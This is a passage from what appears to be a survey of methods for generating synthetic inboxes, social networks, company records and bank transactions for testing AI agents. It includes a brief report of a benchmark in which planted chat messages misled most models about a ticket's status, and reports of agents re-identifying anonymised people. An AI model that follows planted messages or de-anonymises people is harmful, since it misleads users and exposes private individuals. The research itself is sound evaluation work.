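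The program writes the text by filling in templates, without a language model. In the first version, one large company had 74,167 lines of call transcript made from only 42 sentences, and a single call could jump between unrelated subjects. The revised generator gives each call one topic and has 19,794 distinct lines for the same company, though the most common still appears 631 times. Gruenbaum and colleagues accept that templates can't match the range of style, ambiguity and error in human writing, which is a good reason to let a model do the wording, as OrgForge does.

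Exact records are most clearly useful when a tester wants to mislead an agent. In *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon*, Sadon, Gruenbaum and colleagues (2026) asked agents for the status of a support ticket that the ticket system recorded as solved. They had planted chat messages claiming that someone had reopened it. Sixteen of the 19 models followed the messages, in 47 of the 57 runs. Because the grading code contained both the true status and the planted one, it could distinguish agents that relied on the messages from those that made an unrelated mistake, such as naming the wrong employee. If the company's records also contained accidental contradictions, a wrong answer would be much harder to interpret.

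Sadon and colleagues also blocked and recorded every change an agent tried to make. This keeps the precomputed answers correct, but it removes the live effects that make MYPCBENCH feel like a working computer.

### What a random seed can reproduce

Rebuilding a company 66 times works only if every build is the same. A random seed ensures this only until someone changes the generator's code, which its maintainers do often.

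Suppose the sequence of random numbers from a seed begins 7, 2, 9. The program uses the 7 to choose Teresa's hotel and the 2 to set the price of dinner. A developer then adds a line of code that gives Teresa a middle name, and that line runs first. The program now uses the 7 for the middle name, the 2 for the hotel and the 9 for dinner. Every later choice shifts too, so adding a middle name changes the rest of Teresa's records, along with the correct answers to any tasks that testers had written about them.

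Gruenbaum and colleagues avoid this by giving each of the generator's 21 parts, such as those for customers and chat, its own sequence. Each sequence starts from the company's seed combined with a fixed number for that part. Some individual values also get their own sequence, which starts from the seed, the value's purpose and the record it belongs to. A new middle name would then change only the records that contain it.

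They treat dates similarly, measuring every date backwards from one chosen "today". A tester can fix that day, so that a company regenerated a year later is identical, or let it follow the current date, so that the whole history moves forward together. With Faker, inbox dates can move forward while hand-typed calendar dates stay fixed. That can't happen here because every date depends on the same "today".

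MYPCBENCH combines the persona's name with each seeder's name to start its sequences. With the reference date fixed, it produces the same files byte for byte on any machine.

Fixing the seed doesn't necessarily make a run reproducible when a language model is involved, because the seed controls the program's random choices but may not control the model's replies. OrgForge's planners are models, so even the events could differ between runs. Flynt didn't fix a seed for one published run of 1,079 documents, and notes that nobody can reproduce its exact story. He publishes the event log to address this. Documents regenerated from the log will have different wording, but the questions and answers will still be valid.

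### Checking data that has no original

Researchers usually judge synthetic data by how closely it resembles the real dataset it imitates, but an invented company has no real dataset to compare with. *The Era by Eon Benchmark* (2026), a companion paper, acknowledges that the makers of such data therefore have to demonstrate its realism and can't assume it.

The team relies mainly on a scorecard of 28 checks against target statistics, such as 78% of events falling within local business hours. Some are consistency checks, which test whether a response comes after the ticket it answers and whether the ticket's subject, description and comments are about the same problem. Others test whether fields are related as they should be, for example whether larger customers tend to sign larger deals.

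A separate detector checks for signs of automatic generation, such as names that repeat with a number on the end, timestamps at equal intervals, and customers who all have the same number of contacts.

For databases that it generates from a list of business questions, the team adds a test that needs no target statistics. Teresa's bank statement, for example, might be a table with one column for the merchant and one for the amount. A program shuffles each column separately, so the merchants and amounts stay the same, but a coffee might now cost $339.72. If a classifier can't tell the original rows from the shuffled ones, the amounts on the original statement had no relation to the merchants. If it can, the statement passes, which shows that the columns are related but not that the relationship is realistic.

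Gruenbaum and colleagues generated 23 companies twice from the same seeds, with their realism features off and then on. The companies' average on the scorecard rose from 60.3 to 99.1 out of 100, and the share of records flagged by the detector fell from 55.2% to zero. On a seed the team hadn't used in development, the worst company scored 91.

These are good results on tests that the generator was tuned to pass. The generator and the scorecard take their targets from the same table, so a wrong target would produce wrong data that still scored well. Three of the 13 targets are estimates for which the team found no source. No one has calibrated the detector against a large collection of real company records.

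Both instruments also examine the entity graph before the simulators turn it into each product's records, so a simulator that copied the wrong date into Salesforce would not lower the score. The team relies on the design to keep the products consistent with each other, as Flynt relies on his. That is reasonable, but the finished records would be easy to check directly, since the program holds the right value for every field.

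### Events that no rule foresaw

Hand-written rules still limit a world to the events their programmers thought of, as the PersonaTrace comparison suggested. OrgForge's incidents are all failures of computer infrastructure, and Flynt leaves missed legal deadlines and patient safety problems to future work. A programmer writing rules for Teresa's trips might include bookings, charges and cancellations but not think of a hotel refunding one night because there was no hot water.

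In OrgForge, the model proposes events and the program decides whether to accept them. A planner can suggest a type of event that nobody has defined. The validator accepts it if it would produce a chat message, ticket, wiki page or email, and otherwise rejects it and logs it for the developers to consider. This adds some of the variety that defenders of the first view value, while the program still controls the facts.

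The validator can still let through contradictions that the design was meant to prevent. Suppose a planner proposes the hot-water refund and the validator accepts it because Teresa and the hotel both exist and the refund would produce an email. The model can then write the email, but unless the program also has a rule for how a refund changes a bank account, the $169.86 never reaches Teresa's card and the email contradicts her transaction records. It might be better to require the planner to describe any new event using effects that the program already handles, such as a payment from one party to another on a given date.

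There is also little evidence yet on how much variety the planners add. For the run of 1,079 documents, Flynt restricted the validator to known event types so that the models would concentrate on those.

Eon's generator for question-based databases instead uses the model only to design the tables, based on the questions that should be answerable from the data. Code checks and repairs the design, and a seeded program then fills in the rows. The program makes sure that some rows satisfy each question, and it adds near misses, which meet all but one of a question's conditions.

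Near misses would be useful in a personal account. For the task "pay back whoever covered dinner", they could include an earlier dinner for which Teresa has already repaid Owen and a lunch that another friend bought the same weekend. An agent that paid the first friend it found in a message about food would then fail. A program can guarantee that the account contains these near misses and that paying Owen $46 is still the only right answer, whereas a model writing Teresa's life as a story might include them only by chance.

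## Start from real mail, real records or real accounts

The third view is that testers should use data from real people's lives. A hotel's records would contain the hot-water refund that a programmer might not foresee, along with many stranger cases. Generators can miss even simple features of real mail, such as its large number of links, which distinguished the private inboxes from PersonaTrace's emails.

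Real records also tend to match without anyone having to make them consistent. If a hotel charges a guest $339.72, the receipt and the bank entry match because one payment produced both. When two real records disagree, the mismatch has a cause, such as a tip that a diner added after the restaurant printed the bill.

The drawback of real data is that it has no event log. OrgForge's program generates the events itself, so it has a record of what happened. A tester with a real inbox has to work out the ground truth by reading the records, as the agent will, and may get it wrong. For example, the only evidence of who paid for dinner could be a text message from someone offering to "get this one".

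### Four distances from a real person

Suppose Teresa and Owen were real, and a tester wanted to use data from their weekend in Pittsburgh. The tester could choose how much of it to keep.

| Form | What the agent would find | What remains of the real people |
|---|---|---|
| Live account | Teresa's own inbox and bank | Everything |
| Cleaned copy | The same messages, with names and numbers masked | Their wording, habits and movements |
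| Public corpus with names changed | Messages that are already public, under invented names | The same, and anyone can look up the originals |
| Synthetic rebuild | Two invented friends, another city and other sums, but still one night refunded after a complaint | How the records relate to one another |

Testing an agent on a live account is the most realistic option but the least practical. An agent that misread a request could send real money to the wrong person, and tests on live websites carry similar risks. The tester also couldn't repeat the test fairly, because emails from the first attempt would already have gone out. A company that builds tests from copies of its own production conversations avoids these problems, but it has to protect the privacy of the people in them.

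### Why removing names is not enough

The usual way to clean a copy is to run software that finds and masks names, addresses and numbers. *AgentDoxx* (Wen and Li, 2026) measured how well this works against an agent that can search the web. Wen and Li needed texts about people whose identities they knew, so they started with 822 people who had introduced themselves on a Reddit forum and linked to pages about their work. A model used those public facts to write an invented interview with each person, and the team removed direct identifiers. They then had 15 model configurations try to name the interviewee. The best five were right 47% to 48% of the time.

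The researchers tried several further ways of hiding the person's identity in 143 interviews where at least one model had identified the person. The table gives the average accuracy of 12 configurations.

| Change to the interview | Share of characters changed | Correct identifications |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 75.1% |
| Mask named entities | 0.42% | 62.0% |
| Mask named entities, then paraphrase | 1.50% | 45.9% |
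| Replace identifying details with false ones | 0.85% | 34.2% |

After masking, at least one model could still identify 85.3% of the interviewees. Masking fails because much of the identifying information is in ordinary phrases. A job, a project and a span of years can together identify one person without a name. Blocking web search wouldn't remove the risk either, since three open models identified between 15% and 28% of the full set from memory.

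False details worked best, but they had to replace the true ones everywhere. When a replacement missed a passage, the original clue remained searchable. Several models also treated the resulting contradictions as transcription errors and kept their first guess. In a fake account, a missed passage would expose the real person and give the agent under test two records that disagree.

These rates don't apply to the average inbox, because the people in AgentDoxx had published a lot about themselves and the 143 interviews were ones whose subjects models could already identify. But an inbox usually reveals far more than eight interview answers.

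People can be identified from their writing even after their names are removed. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) summarised the posts of 338 users of the forum Hacker News and removed names, handles and links. Their agent correctly named 226 of the users and wrongly named 25, at a cost of $1 to $4 per user. These users were easier to find than most because all of them had linked their accounts to LinkedIn. A calendar or card statement can contain hundreds of times and places, and the paper cites earlier research in which four were enough to single out 95% of the people in a set of mobile phone records.

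More thorough rewriting makes people harder to identify. In *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification*, Li, Wen and Li (2026) started with 53 real interviews that an agent had already traced to a person or a small group. After standard masking, agents could still identify 26 to 40 of them, depending on the model. The team then had a language model find the revealing phrases and write safer replacements, which cut the number to between 0 and 7. The rewritten interviews kept 72% to 76% of the information the team chose to measure.

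Losing a quarter of the detail may be acceptable in an interview study, but it is riskier in an account where a task can depend on one number. If the rewriter changed Owen's "46 for you" to "about 50 for you" and left the bank records unchanged, no payment amount would be clearly correct. To rewrite a whole account safely, a team would need a shared list of replacement facts, much like the list a program uses to generate an account from scratch.

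### Enron's mail under invented names

The only large public collection of real email is Enron's. It holds about 500,000 emails from 150 employees of the energy company. The US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission released them during its investigation. Although the emails are public, the people in them never consented, as *Reinforcement Learning on Benign Facts Amplifies Leakage of Memorized Private Data* (2026) acknowledges.

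In an early use of this mail to build fake accounts, Onaolapo, Mariconti and Stringhini (2016) studied what criminals do with stolen webmail passwords. *What Happens After You Are Pwnd* describes how they created 100 Gmail accounts for the staff of a fictitious company, gave each owner a random combination of common first and last names, and sent each account 200 to 300 Enron emails. They then leaked the passwords and watched the accounts for seven months.

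They adapted the mail in three ways:

- **People.** They matched each recipient in the Enron data to one invented account owner and replaced the original first and last names.
- **Company.** They changed every "Enron" to the name of their fictitious company.
- **Dates.** They moved the timestamps to shortly before the experiment and kept the messages in order. If one email came before another in the original, it still did in the decoy account.

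Giving each person one new name throughout keeps identities consistent, but a search for first and last names can miss nicknames and initials.

Changing the dates of messages can make their contents wrong, even if the messages stay in order. For example, an email sent on Monday 15 October 2001 that says "see you tomorrow, Tuesday" would be wrong if its new date were a Saturday. Moving every message forward by the same whole number of weeks would preserve the weekdays and the gaps between messages, though a "happy Thanksgiving" could still land in the wrong month.

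Criminals accessed 90 of the accounts a total of 326 times. In 224 of those accesses, the visitor logged in and did nothing else. Many were probably just checking that the password worked, but Onaolapo and colleagues acknowledge that some experienced criminals may have decided the account looked fake and left. Enron's mail may have made the accounts less believable, they add, and a visitor could have noticed that no new mail was arriving. The study is therefore a useful example of how to adapt a corpus, but we can't tell from it how convincing the adapted accounts were.

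Real mail may also lack what an experiment needs. In *Email Babel* (2017), a later study of decoy webmail accounts, researchers planted emails with fake financial information and hid them so that criminals would need some effort to find them.

### Invented messages under real names

By contrast, *EmailBench* (Singh, Uniyal and colleagues, 2026) uses a mailbox with real Enron names but newly written messages. This Microsoft benchmark has 206 email and office tasks, in which the agent works for Vince Kaminski, who was Enron's vice-president of research.

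The team first searched the Enron mail for recurring subjects, such as energy trading and regulatory filings, and for working relationships. A program then produced 65 new messages, all dated relative to 10 a.m. on 15 October 2001. Because the corpus contains only email, the team invented 15 calendar events, 15 contacts and 10 to-do items. Finally, they linked the records so that people who attend meetings also send emails, to-do items refer to projects discussed in meetings, and two meetings overlap to give an agent a conflict to find.

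The links are useful, but few of the patterns in real mail survive. For example, a formula marks every third message as unread, whoever sent it. In one task, the agent must work out what share of each sender's emails is unread. In a real inbox, that share would give some indication of whom Kaminski ignored, but here it depends on how the program numbered the messages.

Singh and colleagues kept real people's names, email addresses, job titles and contact details, and they warn readers not to treat the data as anonymous or the messages as things these people said. The links between records would have worked just as well with invented people, so the real names seem to expose people without making the data much more realistic.

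The agent may also already know the people in them, as it may with the characters from *The Office* in MYPCBENCH. The Pile, a public dataset for training language models, contains several copies of the Enron emails, according to *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026). *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) counts 86,689 email addresses and 27,262 phone numbers that appear in both the original Enron corpus and the Pile's version.

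A model trained on that data might fill in a colleague's address from memory. A model trained before the team wrote EmailBench's messages can't have memorised them. This is an advantage over the adapted mail in the Gmail decoys, where a model might recognise an email despite the changes and answer with the original name. As with *The Office*, though, memorisation probably has little effect on most tasks.

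### Keeping the relations and inventing everyone

Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) kept much less of their source material in *One Success Isn't Reliability*. They present Thinkingbox, a sandbox with 507 business tasks such as changing a booking or processing a refund. They developed the tasks from a private collection of support cases obtained from businesses. In these cases, customers left out information the agent needed, and the right action could depend on an approval or an earlier record, both of which are uncommon features in public data.

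The team kept these patterns and invented the rest, including five companies and all the people, contact details, ticket numbers and database rows. A retail order is still linked to its customer, deliveries, payment and support tickets, and an insurance policy to its drivers, vehicles, bills and claims. These links affect what the agent should do. For instance, if a customer already has an open ticket, the agent may need to update it, so an agent that always opens a new ticket will fail.

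Teresa's refund shows how a rebuild can keep the relation between two amounts. The original booking cost $339.72 for two nights, and the hotel refunded exactly one night, $169.86. If the rebuilt booking costs $268.40, the refund has to be $134.20. A tool that replaced each number separately would hide the original amounts but lose this relation.

Reviewers checked every task for leftover identifiers, broken references, wrong dates and linked records that didn't match. Each attempt starts from the same records, so the team could run every task 20 times per model. Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 66.5% of its attempts but completed only 47.5% of the tasks in all 20 attempts. The team couldn't have measured that gap on a live account, because the first attempt would have changed the account.

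The tasks lose some of the messiness of real work. The grader compares the final database with a single correct version, so the team left out cases that had several defensible outcomes. The worlds are also small, with 86 rows of data in the retail one. Li, Ko and colleagues don't claim that their tasks represent business work. The source cases are confidential, so outsiders can't check how closely the tasks follow them. The people involved in a very unusual case might still recognise it, even with every name and number changed.

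### Measuring the distance from real data

A team with real data can measure how far a synthetic version departs from it. *ESDAE* ("Evaluating Synthetic Data for Agent Evaluation") is a framework that compares real and synthetic records of agents at work by their instructions, tool calls and final outputs, and by how well agents do on each set of tasks. *SynAE* (Wang, Maddi and colleagues, 2026) describes what appears to be the same framework in more detail.

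One of their measures compares how often agents use each tool. Suppose that in the real data 50% of tool calls search the mail, 30% read the calendar and 20% make payments, and that in the synthetic data the shares are 30%, 30% and 40%. The *total variation distance* is half the sum of the differences:

½ × (0.20 + 0 + 0.20) = 0.20

Identical shares would give 0, and shares with no overlap would give 1. A related measure compares which tool tends to follow which.

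Two other measures, the average difference in difficulty and the rank correlation, compare agents' results on the real and synthetic tasks. If three agents score 60%, 50% and 40% on the real tasks and 80%, 70% and 60% on the synthetic ones, the average difference is 20 percentage points, but the rank correlation is 1 because the agents finish in the same order. This synthetic test would be good for choosing the best agent but bad for estimating how often it will fail. The framework also checks whether the recorded tool calls and outputs accomplish each task, and how varied the tasks are.

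To test the measures, the team treated three existing agent benchmarks as the real data and made altered copies. In one method, they hid between 10% and 90% of the instruction text and had a model fill in the blanks. The measures detected fine differences in quality, but no single one was enough to judge a dataset.

The framework can't compare a synthetic dataset with real data that a team isn't allowed to see, and that lack of access is often why the team wanted synthetic data. It also covers tasks and tool calls more than the accounts behind them. A dataset with a refund email but no matching bank transaction could still score well if the requests and tool calls looked realistic.

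Direct comparisons of agents on real and invented mail are rare, and the clearest one comes from a vendor. In *Synthetic data is all you need for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Tonic tested its own data generator by replacing Enron with an invented software company of 100 people and 1,964 emails. Training a Qwen3.5 model to answer questions about the invented mail raised its accuracy on questions about Enron's mail from 80.5% to 86.0%. Tonic reports no result for the same model trained on Enron's mail, which might have taught it more.

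Tonic also compared how models ranked on the two sets of mail. The rankings had a Kendall correlation of 0.60, so they agreed on the order of roughly four in five pairs of models. Some of the disagreement may be noise, since the top three models scored within three percentage points of each other on the Enron questions.

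## Should the social graph be fixed first or emerge from the messages?

Owen's text about the cost of dinner makes sense only if he and Teresa know each other. A generator can first record that they have been friends since school, then derive their messages from that fact. The social graph is then part of the ground truth, and a message that doesn't fit it is an error. Alternatively, the generator can write messages between invented people first and build the graph by counting them, labeling Teresa and Owen as friends because they exchanged 200 texts.

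This disagreement doesn't match the division between the three views on where the data should come from. Gaia2 and PersonaTrace both use language models to write the records, but they create the contacts first. A team that starts from real mail has to infer relationships from the messages, because it has little other evidence of them.

### Households before people

Many generators create people one at a time. *MatrAIx* (Li, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes 8.3 billion persona records with a shared list of 1,290 attributes. For the synthetic records, a dependency graph keeps each person's attributes compatible, so no native English speaker has an English proficiency of "none". But the graph doesn't link one person to another, so a program that makes people this way and pairs them up afterwards may have a married woman and no plausible husband for her.

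ProfileFoundry, which Selvam and Ghosh released in June 2026, avoids this by starting with the household:

1. The program draws a household type. In the US version, the chance is 28.5% for a person living alone, 26.5% for a married couple without children and 19% for a couple with adult children at home. Five other types share the rest.
2. The type determines the roles, such as spouse or adult child. Each role comes with an age range, a marital status, a surname rule and the shared address.
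3. The program fills in each person, starting with age. Age limits education (nobody under 21 has a bachelor's degree), both affect the job, and the job sets the salary range.
4. It links the household members and settles their employers, which come from a pool of 250 per country. Two working adults in a household have a 25% chance of sharing an employer, if their jobs allow it. Work email addresses follow from the employer.
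5. It writes the history last, working backwards from the present.

The last step matters because a history written forwards could leave Teresa in Cleveland when her current address is in Columbus. Instead, the latest move always ends at the current address and the latest job change at the current job. The program adds earlier moves and jobs only if the person is old enough to have had them.

A few rules keep the ages plausible. Spouses' ages fall within an 11-year band, with small gaps the most likely. Adult children at home are normally 18 to 28, and the age of the younger parent limits theirs. Siblings are at least three years apart where possible, which makes twins very unlikely. Selvam and Ghosh describe these rules as modelling heuristics, not as facts about families.

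The release contains 100,000 adults in 40,338 households across eight countries, linked by 518,564 directed relationships. "Directed" means that a mother's link to her son and his link to her count separately. A person's *degree*, the number of ties they have, averages about five. Colleagues account for 57% of the links, and relatives, partners and housemates for the rest.

There are no friendships, and family ties exist only within a household. Teresa would have colleagues but not her friend Owen, and she would have a sister only if they lived together. To use these people for personal accounts, a tester would have to add most of their social ties.

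Selvam and Ghosh don't claim that their release accurately models any population, and it contains no written messages. It narrowly missed their own target for matching census figures on age, education and marital status. They didn't compare the household types, age gaps or numbers of ties with real data, or test whether starting with households works better than another order. Their consistency checks are useful for showing that the program followed its rules, but they don't show that the rules are realistic.

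A fixed graph is especially useful for creating deliberately confusing cases. In a pilot test called MatchDesk, models had to decide whether a customer's file and an alert described the same person. The graph supplied hard cases, such as relatives with the same surname and address. With complete evidence, all three models were right at least 95% of the time. When the records didn't contain enough evidence to decide, Kimi-K2.6 still declared a match in 38% of cases. The testers could count these as mistakes only because they knew how much evidence they had removed.

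### Ties that fade without contact

Relationships also change over the years an account covers. Flynt's OrgForge gives every pair of people a weight for the strength of their tie and updates it each simulated day:

weight tomorrow = the larger of 0.5 and (0.97 × weight today + boost)

The boost is 1.5 for a chat, 2 for a one-to-one meeting, 3 for reviewing code together and 4 for handling an incident together. Only the most important contact of the day counts, and a day without contact adds nothing.

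Two colleagues in the same department start with a weight of 10.5. After 30 days without contact, it falls to 10.5 × 0.97³⁰, or about 4.2. If they have a one-to-one meeting the next day, it rises to 0.97 × 4.2 + 2, or about 6.1. Weekly one-to-one meetings from the start would keep it close to its initial value, at about 10.4 after each meeting. With no contact from the start, it would reach the floor of 0.5 after 100 days, which is also the starting weight for most pairs in different departments.

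That may suit an office, but it is too harsh for old friends. Teresa and Owen could go three months without a text and still spend a weekend in Pittsburgh together. In a personal account, family and old friends would need a slower decay or a higher floor.

OrgForge uses the weights, along with people's expertise, to choose who joins a discussion. It also uses the weights to route urgent problems through the company. The length of each tie is 1 divided by its weight, and the program takes the shortest route. An engineer who needs help from a near-stranger will therefore ask a mutual colleague first, because two ties of weight 10 have a total length of 0.2, while a direct tie of weight 0.5 has a length of 2.

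In a personal account, weights could also determine how often each contact writes. For example, if Teresa receives 40 personal messages a week, the program could pick each sender with a probability proportional to that contact's weight.

| Contact | Weight | Expected messages per week | Tone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her sister | 9 | 18 | Private jokes, no greeting |
| Owen | 6 | 12 | Short and casual |
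| A colleague at the dental practice | 4 | 8 | Friendly, mostly about shifts |
| Her landlord | 1 | 2 | Polite, in full sentences |

The kind of relationship, with some adjustment for mood, is a better guide to tone than the weight. If messages became warmer above some weight, a landlord who wrote every day for a fortnight about a burst pipe could start to sound chummy as the weight rose. OrgForge bases the mood adjustment on stress, so an employee whose stress is above 80 out of 100 sounds terse.

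There is also a feedback loop, because contact raises the weight and a higher weight brings more contact. Without a limit, Teresa's sister could gradually crowd out everyone else. OrgForge allows only one boost a day, so even two people who chat every day level off at a weight of 50, where the daily loss of 3% equals the boost of 1.5.

### Friends chosen by a language model

The case for letting the network emerge is that all these numbers are guesses. A list of rules can also easily miss patterns in real networks, such as a few people having far more ties than everyone else. A language model may have learned these patterns from human writing.

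In *LLMs Generate Structurally Realistic Social Networks But Overestimate Political Homophily* (2024), Chang, Chaszczewicz and colleagues had models generate friendships among 50 personas, without any messages, and compared the results with eight real friendship networks. The generated networks had realistic numbers of ties and realistic clustering when the model chose friends as one persona at a time, but had too few ties and broke into separate groups when it produced all the friendships at once. Showing each persona the friendships formed so far also produced a few people with many friends, as in the real networks.

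*Clustering* measures how many of a person's friends know each other. If Teresa has four friends, there are six possible pairs among them. If three of those pairs are friends, her clustering coefficient is 3/6, or 0.5. *When Do LLMs Generate Realistic Social Networks?* (Kilaru, Manikyala and colleagues, 2026) reports an average coefficient of 0.61 in networks generated by GPT-4.1 mini, compared with 0.45 in real networks and about 0.19 in random graphs with the same density as the real ones. The generated networks were more realistic than the random graphs, but they were too tightly knit and split into communities more sharply than real networks do.

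The models also exaggerated political similarity between friends. Earlier research cited by Chang and colleagues found that Twitter ties between supporters of different parties were 47% rarer than chance would produce. In the generated networks, such ties were 82% rarer when each persona chose friends without seeing the others' friendships, and 66% rarer when it could see them. GPT-4o produced none. Adding interests didn't help, because the model invented political ones, giving "social justice" to 62.5% of Democrats and 0.2% of Republicans.

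Kilaru and colleagues found that small changes in the method shifted the bias. Politics was usually the strongest influence on friendship, but age mattered more when the model produced the whole network at once. Writing the prompt in Hindi made religion matter more for the same personas. They ran each condition only twice, and they tested only GPT-4.1 models, so newer models may behave differently.

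These biases could affect test results. If all of Teresa's friends share her politics, an agent can infer her views from almost any message she receives, which makes a privacy test easier to fail. If nearly all of them know each other, an agent checking a stranger's claim to be "a friend of Owen's" will find mutual acquaintances more easily than it would in a real account.

### Networks that grow from conversations

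*Can LLM Agents Simulate Dynamic Networks?* (Miao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies networks that emerge entirely from messages, with agents writing emails and the network recording who wrote to whom. It compares the simulated mail with two real collections, Enron's and ten years of mail from the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards. One measure is *reciprocity*, the share of directed links that also run the other way. It is 0.30 for Enron and 0.28 for the task force, so for most links in both collections, the recipient never wrote back.

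The team gave each agent a persona and 32 days of past email, and activated all the agents every three hours. Over time the agents no longer started new conversations, and email traffic nearly stopped. The error in reciprocity was 0.44, compared with 0.17 for a network made by randomly rewiring the real one.

Having 10% of the people send their real historical emails on schedule helped, because it gave the others something to respond to. The agents then wrote too much, so the team also used a Hawkes process, the kind of bursty timing that Opal uses, to decide when each agent could act. This cut the error in reciprocity from 0.31, when every agent was woken at fixed intervals, to 0.11, and largely restored the weekend lull.

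Both repairs came from outside the conversations and relied on real mail, and Teresa has none to supply the triggers or timing. Miao and colleagues suggest inventing outside events for such cases, but then a program or a writer again decides what happens before anyone sends a message.

Social platforms populated by agents show how much an emergent graph depends on the setting. Holtz (2026), in *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph*, examined the first three and a half days of Moltbook, a forum for AI agents, and found a reciprocity of 0.197, compared with 0.30 to 0.70 on some human networks. About 93% of comments received no reply. *Structural Divergence Between AI-Agent and Human Social Networks in Moltbook* (2026) reports high clustering and a tendency for well-connected agents to interact with poorly connected ones, a combination unusual among people.

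*An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics in Large Language Model Agents* (Hashemi and Macy, 2026) found that Chirper.ai, another network of agents, had reciprocity similar to that of human networks, but an odd surplus of accounts with about 10 to 25 connections. Over time, the agents' posts also became less like their backstories and more like the posts of the accounts they were connected to. In a fake account, this drift means that the persona no longer matches the person who appears to be writing the messages.

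Public forums differ from private mail, so these figures can't predict what an emergent inbox would look like. A more basic problem is that message counts are a poor guide to how people are related. A sister who prefers to phone would look like a distant acquaintance. If the agent has to get a password from "my mom", the grader must be able to identify her, however rarely she writes.

For most agent tests, it therefore makes sense to fix the relationships that tasks depend on and let contact change their strength. Emergent networks are better suited to questions about the network itself. Miao and colleagues, for example, used one to study how phishing spreads through a company.

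### Three checks on the finished mail

Whichever way a team builds the graph, it can test the mail afterwards.

**Every email address should match exactly one person or organisation.** A program can check this by looking up each address in the From, To and Cc fields. Strangers and spammers need entries too, marked as outsiders. Similarly, 17,844 people in ProfileFoundry have a spouse who isn't in the dataset, and their records note this instead of pointing to a missing person. The program should also check that links between people go both ways, as all 49,072 of ProfileFoundry's links to a spouse or partner in the dataset do.

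**Both mailboxes hold the same thread.** Each email has an identifier, and a reply carries the identifier of the message it answers. For every message in Teresa's sent folder, the program looks for a copy in each recipient's mailbox with the same identifier, time and text. A missing copy is acceptable only if the event log contains a deletion or a failed delivery. Many tests include only the user's mailbox, but a team can still generate Owen's for the comparison and discard it afterward. If the team doesn't generate Owen's mailbox, it can at least check that the text quoted in his replies matches what Teresa sent.

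The hardest check is whether a message reveals something its sender couldn't know, because such a message can still pass the other two checks. To catch this, the program needs a list of when each person learned each fact.

| Fact | When Teresa learns it | When Owen learns it |
|---|---|---|
| The hotel is booked | Thu 24 Sept, 20:14, from the confirmation | Thu 24 Sept, 20:31, from Teresa's text |
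| Her share of dinner is $46 | Sun 18 Oct, 19:02, from Owen's text | Sat 17 Oct, when he pays |
| The hotel is refunding one night | Wed 21 Oct, 10:40, from the hotel's email | Not yet |

If Owen texts on Thursday 22 October that he's glad about the refund, the check fails. It would pass if the event log included a phone call in which Teresa told him.

Such leaks are likely when one model writes both sides of a conversation. *Is this the real life?* (Zhou, Su et al., 2024) compares this method with two separate agents, each with private information. Human judges found the single-author conversations more natural, but price negotiations in them always ended in a deal, while the separate agents sometimes walked away. Judging only by style would therefore favour the conversations with less realistic behaviour.

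Telling a model that a character doesn't know something often doesn't stop the character from revealing it. Zhang (2026), in *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models*, gave models scenes containing a secret marked as something the character couldn't perceive. Each scene had a twin with a different secret, so that lucky guesses would cancel out. When the secret was in a private message the character couldn't read, characters played by 11 open-weight models named it 72 percentage points more often than they named the twin's secret. Five of six proprietary models rarely leaked secrets from speech the character couldn't hear or understand. But changing the prompt format raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's leak rate for unheard speech from zero to 21 points.

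The leaks stopped when Zhang gave the model only what the character had observed. *SOTOPIA-TOM* (2026) applies the same restriction in a simulator for groups of agents. A direct message reaches only the listed recipients, and the program assembles a separate view for each agent at every turn. Similarly, to write Owen's texts, a generator would give the model Owen's messages and experiences but not the rest of Teresa's inbox.

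Finding leaks in finished mail is harder than preventing them. Zhang's scoring program agreed with human annotators on 773 of 782 replies, but it had to recognise only 12 objects and 12 places. Ordinary mail contains hints and paraphrases that a list of words would miss. The twin scenes suggest testing the generator itself by changing the refund from $169.86 to $120, regenerating Owen's messages, and checking whether any of them mention the new amount.

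## Can generated transactions add up?

Payments are the hardest part of a fake account to generate because the amounts have to add up. An agent can still work out what Teresa owes Owen if his texts to her are slightly too formal. But if one of her bank balances is $20 too high, every later balance is wrong too, and an agent that adds up the entries will find the mistake.

An *invariant* is a rule that must hold after every step. For a bank account, the basic invariant is that the current balance equals the opening balance plus everything paid in, minus everything paid out.

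### What a language model does alone

*PersonaLedger* (Yuan, Farnan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a model writing a card history without help. The team, most of whom work at the US bank Capital One, gave Llama-3.3-70B a simple prompt and printed 20 of the resulting entries, covering nine days in July.

In those nine days, the cardholder goes to the same supermarket six times and spends $872.94 there. On the fifth day, a $1,500 payment goes to the card, although the nine earlier charges in the excerpt total only $698.18. An older debt could explain the difference, but Yuan and colleagues attribute it to a miscomputed balance. They also report that the model failed to charge the excerpt's four subscriptions again in the next billing cycle. Two purchases are out of order, with a sandwich bought at 12:45 listed after groceries bought at 18:00.

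The team also found gaps that are harder to see in a short excerpt. Large purchases were missing, weekends and holidays looked much like other days, and nobody ran out of money.

Asking a model for transactions that add up to a given total doesn't guarantee that they will. *Automating Financial Statement Audits with Large Language Models* (2025) includes a prompt for inventing transactions for each line of a company's accounts, with the requirement that they sum to the figure on that line. Anyone using this prompt still has to add up the transactions to check that they match.

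### Why errors grow with length

If a model gets each entry right with probability p and its errors are independent, its chance of getting n entries in a row right is pⁿ. *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (Pai and Xian, 2026) calculates that 99% accuracy per step gives only about a 14% chance of completing 196 steps without a mistake. The average account in PersonaLedger has 1,242 entries. At 99% accuracy, the chance of getting them all right would be about 1 in 260,000. An even chance would require 99.94% accuracy per entry.

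However, errors aren't always independent. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) had models keep a running total of numbers they looked up in a list. The models made more mistakes when the conversation already contained wrong answers, even ones the researchers had planted. Larger models had the same problem, but models that reasoned before answering largely avoided it.

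Keeping track of a balance can be harder for a model than doing the arithmetic. Pai and Xian had a model compute a cryptographic hash through 196 calls to simple tools, carrying four numbers from one round to the next. With one provider, it got the right answer in 21 of the 34 runs it finished. When a second model did the arithmetic, correcting all of the second model's errors didn't fix runs in which the first model had passed on a wrong number.

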